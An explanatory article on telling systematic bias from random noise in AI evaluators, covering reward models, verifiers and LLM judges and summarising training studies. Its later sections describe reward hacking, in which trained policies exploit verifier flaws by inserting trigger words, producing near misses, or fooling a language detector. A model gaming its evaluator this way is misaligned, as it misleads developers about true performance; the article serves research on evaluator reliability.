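# Telling systematic bias from random noise in AI evaluators

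## What are bias and noise in an AI evaluator?

An AI evaluator is a learned model or a program whose scores stand in for a judgment of quality. Developers use evaluators to train language models, grade them on benchmarks and monitor them in use, largely because no team of people could read that many responses. Some of an evaluator's mistakes are noise, or random error, as when the same answer gets a 6 on one occasion and an 8 on the next for reasons unrelated to the answer. Others are bias, or systematic error, as when long answers get a point more than they deserve. Averaging many scores removes most of the noise but not the bias, and a model trained on those scores can learn to write longer answers to get the extra point.

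### Reward models, verifiers and LLM judges

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's choices between competing responses and fit the reward model to those choices. Third, the language model, now called the "policy", writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that scored well. Because fitting on pairs only pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's, the score has no fixed unit, and an error in it is meaningful only by comparison with another response.

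Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual loop. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, the verifier scores each 1 or 0, and the algorithm reinforces the responses that score above their group's average. Some verifiers compare a final answer with an answer key, some run a program against tests, and some are language models given a reference answer. A verifier that matches text may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", which is a false negative. Accepting a wrong response is a false positive, and the survey cites LLM judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

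An LLM judge is a language model with written instructions to score a response or to choose between two. Judges grade most open-ended benchmarks, which have no answer key. The judging prompt of MT-Bench, an early benchmark of chat questions, includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, so its designers evidently expected these to sway the judge. Judges also supply rewards in training. To extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, developers break quality into a rubric of explicit criteria, have a judge assess each one, and combine the results into one reward (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent reports on large-scale training describe rubric-guided, model-generated and programmatic rewards, so one policy can pick up the errors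 of several kinds of evaluator.

### The score as quality plus two errors

Let $s_r(x,y)$ be the score that an evaluator gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$ on the $r$-th judging. Then

$$s_r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_r$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is the error that comes back every time the evaluator meets this prompt and response, and $e_r$ is an error drawn afresh at each judging, with an average of zero. Averaging $n$ judgings divides the variance of $e_r$ by $n$ and does nothing to $b$. If $b$ is 1 point and $e_r$ has a standard deviation of 2, a single score has an expected squared error of 1 + 4 = 5. The average of a hundred scores has one of 1.04, nearly all of it bias.

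Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use an error equation for human judgment that adds squared bias to squared noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) applies it to radiation oncologists who outline tumours. A doctor's habit of drawing larger outlines than colleagues do counts as noise there, because the result depends on which doctor does the drawing. When one LLM judge scores everything, the same kind of habit is a bias, because no other judge could have given the scores.

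When an evaluator chooses between two responses, the decomposition applies to the log-odds that one of them wins. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) splits these log-odds into a preference that belongs to the item, effects of the judge and of the presentation, and a residual. But the item's preference in that model is a consensus of the judges, so a mistake they all share counts as quality.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines random and systematic error for verifiers that return 1 or 0. An error is random if, given the true verdict, it is independent of both the prompt and the response. Otherwise it is systematic, as when a verifier accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one, or any answer that contains a particular word. The condition "given the true verdict" is needed because an unbiased verifier will accept more long answers if long answers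 are right more often. A verifier has a length bias only if it treats long and short answers differently when they are equally right or equally wrong.

Under this definition, a systematic error need not recur every time the verifier judges the same answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong long answers and 10% of wrong short ones, with a fresh random draw for each verdict. Individual verdicts are unpredictable, but the error is systematic because its rate depends on length. In the formula, the average excess for long answers belongs to $b$ and the remaining scatter to $e_r$. A verifier that accepts 10% of all wrong answers, regardless of their features, is lenient but makes only random errors.

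Lopsided error rates therefore don't show whether a judge's error is uniform or depends on the prompt. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check constructed science answers against ten-element checklists, where it was known in advance which elements each answer contained. The judge accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones. Uniform leniency could produce these rates, but five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and errors concentrated on particular lines depend on the prompt.

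Four biases recur in the research on evaluators. Position bias is a tendency to favour the response shown in a particular place, such as the first of two. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer responses regardless of their content. Self-preference is a tendency to favour the evaluator's own output more than its quality warrants. Sycophancy is a preference for responses that agree with the user's stated view, whether or not that view is right.

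### Why repeatability does not settle the matter

A judge that always gives the same response the same score has no repeat noise, but it may still be wrong on every long answer. Lambert mentions a common way to get steadier ratings: setting the judge's sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to 0. This reduces the repeat noise $e_r$ but doesn't change the bias $b$.

A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that were highly repeatable but favored one position. Both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, close to perfect agreement with themselves. Every pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time, but one position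 won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons and about 63% of Gemini's.

High repeatability can also be an artefact of caching. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) sent each judging request three times through a commercial gateway, and 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the gateway had stored the first reply and was returning copies of it. Had this gone undetected, every judge would have appeared to have zero noise.

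When researchers compare several AI judges, the stable differences between judges tend to be larger than the random variation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times and then compared three judges. Scores for the same sample varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs. On MT-Bench, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in a benchmark score, at its default settings, to offsets between judges. Averaging over many questions shrinks the other sources of variance but not these offsets. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at temperature 1, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. If two judges differ by a steady amount, at least one of them is biased, but finding out which requires an outside standard.

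Agreement among the parts of a single grading pass is even weaker evidence. Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency and got 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free verdicts. A single judge using a single prompt adds no variation of its own to this coefficient, and errors that the judge repeats within a response can't be told apart from real differences between responses.

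### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an AI judge scores four responses five times each on a ten-point scale, and a careful expert provides the reference scores. The spread is the standard deviation of the judge's five scores for each response.

| Response | Reference | Judge's five scores | Mean | Mean error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long 1 | 6 | 8, 7, 8, 9, 8 | 8.0 | +2.0 | 0.7 |
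| Long 2 | 5 | 6, 6, 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | +1.0 | 0.7 |
| Short 1 | 7 | 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Short 2 | 6 | 5, 5, 4, 6, 5 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.7 |

The mean error is +1.5 for the long responses and −0.5 for the short ones, a gap of 2 points in favour of length. The spread is the same in every row, so it can't be used to detect this gap. The gap also changes which response ranks first, from Short 1 in the expert's scores to Long 1 in the judge's. Averaging more scores per response would only make the judge's ranking look more reliable.

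Length does not explain all of the remaining error. Long 1's error is half a point above the average for long responses and Long 2's is half a point below, and the two short responses split in the same way. Some of this may be noise, since the mean of five scores still varies by about 0.3. If the half-point differences remained after five hundred scores for each response, they would not be noise.

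### Stable item-level error

Stable item-level error recurs whenever the evaluator judges the same item but follows no known property of the text. For example, a judge might misread a unit in one particular answer and mark it down on every run. Like bias, this error remains when the judgment is repeated. Across many different answers, though, some misreadings raise scores and others lower them, so they tend to cancel as noise does.

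The four invented responses are too few to establish a length bias. A t-test on their mean errors gives the 2-point gap a standard error of about 0.7 on two degrees of freedom, so the gap is not significant at the usual 5% level and could be an accident of these four items. Scoring the same responses more times would barely help, so the evaluator would need to score more responses.

Anand's model of a benchmark score makes the bookkeeping explicit. It has terms for the system under test ($s$), the item ($i$), the judge ($j$) and the run ($r$), along with their interactions. When the aim is to compare systems, the error variance is

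$$\frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma^2_{si} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_j n_r}\right)$$

with $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs. Run noise is $\sigma_e^2$, and it is the only term that repetition reduces. Stable item-level error sits in $\sigma_{sij}^2$, one judge's peculiar treatment of one system's answer to one item, and it falls as items accumulate. A judge's standing preference for a system is $\sigma_{sj}^2$. No number of items reduces it, only more judges. With a single run per item, $\sigma_{sij}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ merge and no calculation can separate them, which is why Anand used three. And if every judge on the panel favours the same system for the same bad reason, the preference passes for a real difference between systems.

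This category of item-level errors is provisional, because the errors may share a property that no one has noticed yet. If someone later finds that the misread answers all came from tables, those errors would be reclassified as a bias.

### Exploitable error

During training, it matters whether the policy can find the pattern in the evaluator's errors. An exploitable error is a systematic error in a response's favour that the policy can learn to trigger. The invented judge's inflated scores for long answers are exploitable because any policy can write more. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so exploitability depends on both the evaluator and the policy. A verifier that rejects every answer in some subject area also makes a systematic error, but the policy cannot exploit this error because it does not choose its prompts.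 Egashira and colleagues trained models against verifiers with deliberately planted errors, and the outcomes ranged from slower learning to complete collapse.

### What the error is measured against

Whether a verdict in the table counts as an error depends on the expert's column. The reference judgment, the verdict that counts as correct, may come from an answer key, a test suite or a human rating, and choosing one requires deciding what the score is for. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a right answer reached through flawed steps. Accepting it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not an error if the designer wants correct answers.

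References contain mistakes too, even in technical subjects. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of ratings of steps in mathematical solutions. Human ratings of open-ended text are also noisy and biased. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, includes an example in which an expert grades responses by hand and compares an LLM judge with those grades. The method can establish that the judge is consistently stricter than the expert, but concluding that the judge is wrong requires assuming that the expert is right.

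The assumption is not always safe. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of two competing answers and reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. This does not prove that the voters based their choices on form, since better answers may simply look different. But a judge could agree with people fairly often while considering only form, and a check against those votes would count the agreement in its favour.

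Some items have no single correct rating because their criteria can validly be read in more than one way. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A sarcastic remark, for example, may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most rating tasks still force a single choice, and people and language models choose differently. A judge that always chooses "toxic" in such cases will show a consistent error against human raters who tend to choose "harmless", although neither has misjudged the remark. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation against forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could mark every rating they considered reasonable.

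## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of error?

Random errors in a verifier mostly slow training down. Systematic errors may also just slow it down, but they can instead stall it well short of what the model could reach, or destroy the skill the model was supposed to learn. The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicts which of these will happen. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR, where a verdict is either right or wrong and researchers can introduce errors at a chosen rate.

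### Why random errors only rescale the reward

Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of right answers that a verifier accepts, and FPR, the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the errors are random, these two numbers describe the verifier completely. Write $r^*=1$ for a right answer and $r^*=0$ for a wrong one. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,r^*$$

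RLVR algorithms compare each response with the average of its group, so any reward that every response receives equally cancels out. A perfect verifier gives a right answer 1 point more than a wrong one. Verifier errors shrink that gap, on average, to $J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$, known as Youden's index. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6. One that flips a fraction $p$ of its verdicts at random has $J = 1-2p$.

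A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides each response's lead by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a policy over time. If $w$ is the policy's probability of answering a given prompt wrongly, then in the simplest version of their model

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

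where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign sets the direction of learning. With J above zero, wrong answers die out, and at a J of 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. At zero, acceptance carries no information about correctness and the policy drifts without improving. Below zero, the verifier accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones and the policy gets steadily worse. Hence the "rate, not fate" of the positive case: noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

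To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the unit tests' verdicts at chosen rates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. Training raised this score to 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% at a J of 0.7 and 13.4% at a J of zero. At a J of −0.1, the score fell to 0.16%. The scores moved in the predicted directions, but the runs lasted only two passes through the data, which was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

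Even for random errors, the result depends on the kind of error as well as on J. At a J of 0.3, a verifier that erred only by rejecting right answers left the model at 16.0%, and one that erred only by accepting wrong answers left it at 14.6%. The $\sigma(w)$ in the formula may explain the difference. While the model is still wrong 87% of the time, the overly strict verifier rewards few responses, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, and the overly lenient one rewards most, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Dividing by these makes the push towards right answers 2.3 times as strong under the strict verifier. Late in training, when most answers are right, the push is stronger under the lenient one.

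Whether training with a noisier verifier reaches the same final accuracy also depends on the training recipe. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting model. Rad and colleagues show that the policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward, at a point that depends on J. With a noisier verifier, it settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

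### How much noise training tolerates

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them. With 40% reversed, where J is only 0.2, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is zero, training failed.

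Programming results look similar. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and measured an average loss of under 1 point at noise rates up to 20%, about 2 points at 30%, and a clear drop at 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, though, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

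In both experiments, a flip reversed the verdicts on all the responses to a question together. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping responses one by one would hardly count as noise, because it would only make rewards sparser and slow convergence. But Plesner and colleagues found that, at a 10% noise rate, flipping individual responses or individual test results lowered the best validation reward by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while flipping whole groups of responses lowered it by less than 1 point. Most of the individual-flip settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

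There is good reason to expect some difference, even though the average reward is the same in both cases. Reversing a whole group's rewards flips the sign of every response's advantage (its reward relative to the group average). If this happens with probability $p$, the average signal is exactly $1-2p$ times the clean one. If all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, reversing all eight rewards leaves them tied, and the policy correctly learns nothing from them. If each reward is instead flipped independently with 10% probability, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response gets a different reward from the rest. Dividing by the group's small standard deviation then magnifies its advantage. These accidental rewards don't favour any particular wrong answer, so they add scatter to the training signal without pushing it in a consistent direction.

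Tolerance also varies widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B performed poorly under noise in Lv and colleagues' experiments, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed at 30% flips, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a harsher test, which replaced the answer key for a question with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were corrupt. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong answers.

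Qwen may have needed little from the verifier. When Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, without checking the answer, its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%. The score later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of room to answer. If a reward that ignores correctness can work almost as well as a correct one, then a good score at 40% noise reflects the model as much as the method. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes, from a wider set of tasks, that models withstand noisy rewards on tasks they can already do fairly well.

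In the extreme case, a reward with a J of zero still seems to improve the model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer competition, AIME 2025, and Llama models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other explanations are that the training algorithm can, as a side effect, amplify habits the model already has, or that the model is simply strong. The cause is still disputed, which makes MATH-500 results with Qwen2.5 models, including the 72.02, weak evidence about noise in general.

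### Delay, plateau and collapse

Random flips in a verifier's verdicts give the policy no pattern to exploit. To see what happens when the errors do follow a pattern, Egashira and colleagues used a task in which they could control every error, adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each, using fresh problems throughout, and repeated the main experiment for 250 steps on OLMo3-32B. They set the difficulty so that both smaller models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. They then introduced one kind of verifier error at a time and tested each trained model on 500 new problems.

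| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct | Usual course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
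| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy runs below the ideal curve but ends up near it. How near depends on when training stops, as OLMo's 80.0% with random rejections shows. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then levels off below the ideal curve. In a collapse, accuracy falls, in this case to almost zero. The larger OLMo model showed the same three patterns.

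The plateaus occurred because the verifier accepted near misses and the policy learned to produce them. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was passing. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, so none stood out from the average and learning stopped. In the formula for random error, J had fallen to zero from a much higher starting value, so measuring it before training would have been misleading.

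J cannot explain the collapse. The verifier with the "python" trigger accepted every right answer, so its TPR was 1 and J, which was therefore 1 − FPR, could never drop below zero. Under a theory of random errors, that would allow slow learning or none, but not a fall from 20% to under 1%. The theory fails here because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, when in fact a wrong answer passed exactly when it contained the word. If the policy's ordinary answers are right half the time, they earn 0.5 on average, while an answer containing the word earns 1, so training favours the word even if using it makes the arithmetic worse.

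The effect of rewarding a particular word on a model's arithmetic depends on the habits that come with the word. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly, but the model rewarded for "python" began writing code it couldn't run and made up the output.

### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

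$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is how far above or below its group's average a perfect verifier would score response $y$. The value is positive when responses with the trigger are better than average and negative when they are worse.

To find out how well this predicts the damage, they took three-word phrases that the untrained model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained a separate model against each of about 60 of them. In every run, the verifier accepted any response that contained the chosen phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

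| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Frequency before training | Final true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with the right answers they accompany, and the policy reaches a plateau. A phrase with a negative conditional advantage can either fade or take over. "Let me verify" was rare enough to fade as the policy improved, and the result was about as good as clean training. "Reason step by" was about twice as common and had almost the same conditional advantage, but it took over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

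The conditional advantage explains the results better than the error rate does, but it isn't yet a practical test. Computing it requires true verdicts and, worse, advance knowledge of the trigger, and someone auditing a real verifier usually has neither.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. When the verifier accepted near misses both above and below the right answer, training reached a plateau. When it accepted them on only one side, it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but did more harm, especially to OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors taught the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

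A very high error rate can be fairly harmless. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at the start included nearly every correct answer. Training was slow but recovered because the policies learned to avoid rejection. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. False negatives train the policy to avoid some feature, which does little harm if the policy can still answer correctly without it.

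The effect of a trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When "python" secured a pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and Qwen recovered after an initial fall. At 50%, neither policy exploited the trigger and both learned almost normally, probably because ordinary answers earn more reward once they are right more often than the trigger works. So a systematic error that only raises the probability of acceptance can be much less dangerous than one that guarantees it.

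Some errors are hard to exploit because the policy can't easily learn to produce the outputs that trigger them. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a set range. In most cases the policy didn't learn to target the range, fewer than 30% of wrong answers passed, and the error only delayed training. The worst plateaus came with ranges near the length a well-trained model would reach anyway. This error is narrower than the usual length bias, which rewards every extra sentence and so lets the policy raise its reward gradually by writing longer answers.

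A flaw that ruins one policy can also leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger that had ruined the other models had no effect on it. But it did worse than they had when the verifier accepted near misses, collapsing at all but the tightest tolerance.

Runs that had plateaued were only delayed when a perfect verifier replaced the flawed one for one step in every ten. Runs that had collapsed needed the perfect verifier for one step in every two. Even then, the policies generally kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier therefore accepted everything, and the useful training signal came from the perfect one.

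These results all come from one arithmetic task with errors that the experimenters wrote by hand. Real verifiers have several flaws at once, and flaws interact. Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rejection of English answers, giving the rejection priority. Qwen was only delayed, since it answered in Chinese and did not need the word, but OLMo collapsed.

### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

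The word triggers worked on every problem. Many real false positives work on only one, as when the tests for a single programming task miss a particular bug. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how much this difference matters in a workshop paper, *Wrong the Same Way*. Their task was the 64 multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, with any two-digit string as a possible response. Because the task is so small, they could compute the exact probability of each of the 100 responses to every prompt at each step of training.

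For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer, so its false-positive rate was always 1 in 99. Li and colleagues varied only the share of prompts that had the same planted answer, which they call the answer's universality, $u$. At $u = 1/64$ every prompt had a different planted answer, and at $u = 1$ all 64 prompts had the same one.

Universality matters because one set of weights produces the answers to all the prompts. Suppose that the verifier accepts "37" as the answer to 6 × 7. Rewarding it there also makes "37" a little more likely as the answer to 8 × 9. If the verifier rejects it on 8 × 9, training pushes it down there, and that push carries over to 6 × 7. Let $V$ be the share of the policy's answers that pass. An accepted answer earns $1-V$ more than average and a rejected one earns $V$ less. If every prompt has an equal pull, the net push on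 the shared wrong answer is proportional to

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

A wrong answer therefore spreads if the share of prompts on which the evaluator accepts it is larger than the policy's pass rate $V$, and recedes if it is smaller. Since $V$ rises during training, the same answer can spread early and recede later. The false-positive rate doesn't appear in the formula.

Some prompts influence training more than others, so Li and colleagues replace $u$ with an effective universality, which weights each prompt by how likely the model is to give the wrong answer on it and by how strongly an update on it affects the other prompts. A mistake that the verifier accepts on a quarter of the prompts can behave like a nearly universal one if the model rarely makes it on the rest.

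The main outcome is the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted response is wrong, averaged over prompts. It was 0.128 before training. When each prompt had its own wrong answer, it was 0.025 after training, and true accuracy was 0.974. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, it was 0.160, and true accuracy was 0.840. The fall in the first case is clear, but the rise in the second is not, because the ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, with a median below the starting value.

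The evidence that sharing is responsible is stronger. Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the network, so that an update on one prompt could not affect another, and the dependence on universality disappeared. In a separate experiment that varied universality and the false-positive rate eightfold each, universality explained 43% of the variance in how far hacking shifted, and the false-positive rate explained 12%.

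The most useful result for repairing a verifier comes from Li and colleagues, who compared two patches. Their original verifier accepted two wrong answers on each prompt, one shared by all prompts and one unique to that prompt. One patch removed the shared answer, and the other removed all the unique ones. Each eliminated exactly 64 errors, so counting errors would not distinguish them. After training, true accuracy was 0.987 with the shared answer removed and 0.909 with the unique answers removed, a gap of 8 points. At three times the learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in all four cases, so the training curve would not have revealed the lower true accuracy.

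Sharing parameters across prompts explains only part of the gap. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt still showed a gap of 6 points. At the lower learning rate, that leaves about 2 of the 8 points for sharing, which is too few to distinguish from zero. At the higher rate, it leaves about 32 of the 38.

These numbers can't safely be applied to a real language model. The network has about 100,000 parameters, compared with billions in Qwen-2.5-7B, and Li and colleagues had put the wrong answers into its earlier training, so they did not emerge on their own. The effect also depends on the learning rate. With the main optimizer, training suppressed the answers peculiar to one prompt in all ten runs at the three lowest rates and amplified them in all ten at the two highest. But at every learning rate where training remained stable, more widely accepted mistakes ended up more common.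 The formula is also only a rough guide, because it covers just one of the routes by which prompts affect one another, and the others were about as strong.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gupta and Joshi point out in their survey that two papers with seemingly contradictory titles, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study different kinds of error. In the first, Plesner and colleagues randomly flipped the verifier's verdicts, drawing new flips each time a question came up. The second used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, and the average score loss over five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. A wrong key is a stable item-level error that rewards the same wrong answer on every pass, so repetition reinforces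 the mistake, whereas fresh flips would tend to cancel.

In one study that the survey covers, random errors produced losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. The study used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty but left out clipping, a standard limit on how far a single update can move the policy. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points. The theory's prediction of equal final performance assumes unlimited training and no penalty, so the large losses don't refute it, but developers train with fixed budgets and often with penalties.

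Errors in real verifiers are harmless in some cases and harmful in others. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these leaks raised the training reward by about 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow in any of the three families. But close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that Zhang could identify in advance, so the average hides problems on those tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that such leaks don't spread because each is specific to one task. However, nobody has yet measured universality in a real test suite, and their small model would predict that such leaks shrink, which happened in only one of Zhang's three families.

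LLM judges used as verifiers have fared worse in some experiments, where the policy found text that the judge would nearly always accept and wrote little else. Overall accuracy is only a rough predictor of this failure. In one study in the survey, training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than when it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, at which random errors would only have slowed the policy's learning. So those judges' errors were probably not random, or their accuracy fell as the policy changed.

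A policy's sensitivity to noise is also a poor predictor of whether it will exploit errors. Llama-3.1-8B, which did badly with random flips, hacked little or not at all in another experiment, even after training on data that included hacking examples. Two Qwen models given the same data began hacking within 100 steps. A more capable policy can recover from more noise and also find more loopholes.

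Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses, at both the start and the end of training, alongside a more trustworthy measure of success. Few studies do so. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Researchers have audited verifiers of long AI-agent tasks, but the survey found no study that trained a policy against such a verifier to see what effect its errors have.

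## Does the same hold for reward models trained on preferences?

The same largely holds for reward models. Random error still makes training less efficient, and systematic error still gives the policy something to exploit. But reward models differ from verifiers in two ways. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so any noise it learns from people's choices becomes a fixed error. Its scores also usually have no upper limit, so one response with an extremely high score can count for more than thousands of ordinary ones.

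### Keeping the best of 16 responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose n is 16, response quality has a variance of 1, and the reward model's error has a variance of 2. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the scores have a variance of 3.

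The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 × √3 = 3.06 points above average. Quality supplies a third of the variance in the scores, so it also supplies a third of this lead:

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 1.77\sqrt{3} = \frac{1.77}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.02$$

A perfect evaluator would have gained 1.77.

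This calculation doesn't depend on the source of the error. If the error is all noise, the other 2.04 points of the winner's lead are luck. If half of the error variance is noise and half is a length bias, 1.02 points are luck and 1.02 are a bonus for length. The winning score and the gain in quality are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to distinguish the two after one round of selection. The winners would also be 1.02 standard deviations longer than average under the biased evaluator, but only someone who already suspected a length bias would think to measure this.

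### What repeated training changes

Suppose the developer trains the policy until its average response matches the winners, has it write 16 more responses, and repeats the process. The policy can learn the winners' quality and length but not the random errors that raised their scores, because new responses come with new random errors. After five rounds, quality has risen by 5.1 standard deviations under either evaluator. The average score has risen by 5.1 points under the noisy evaluator, all from better quality, and by 10.2 points under the biased one, half of it from length.

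The bias does more damage once quality stops improving. If all 16 responses are equally good, a purely noisy evaluator picks one at random and the policy doesn't change. The biased evaluator's scores still vary with length, so each round adds 1.77/√2 = 1.25 standard deviations of length, more than before. If answers eventually get worse as they get longer, quality falls while the score keeps rising.

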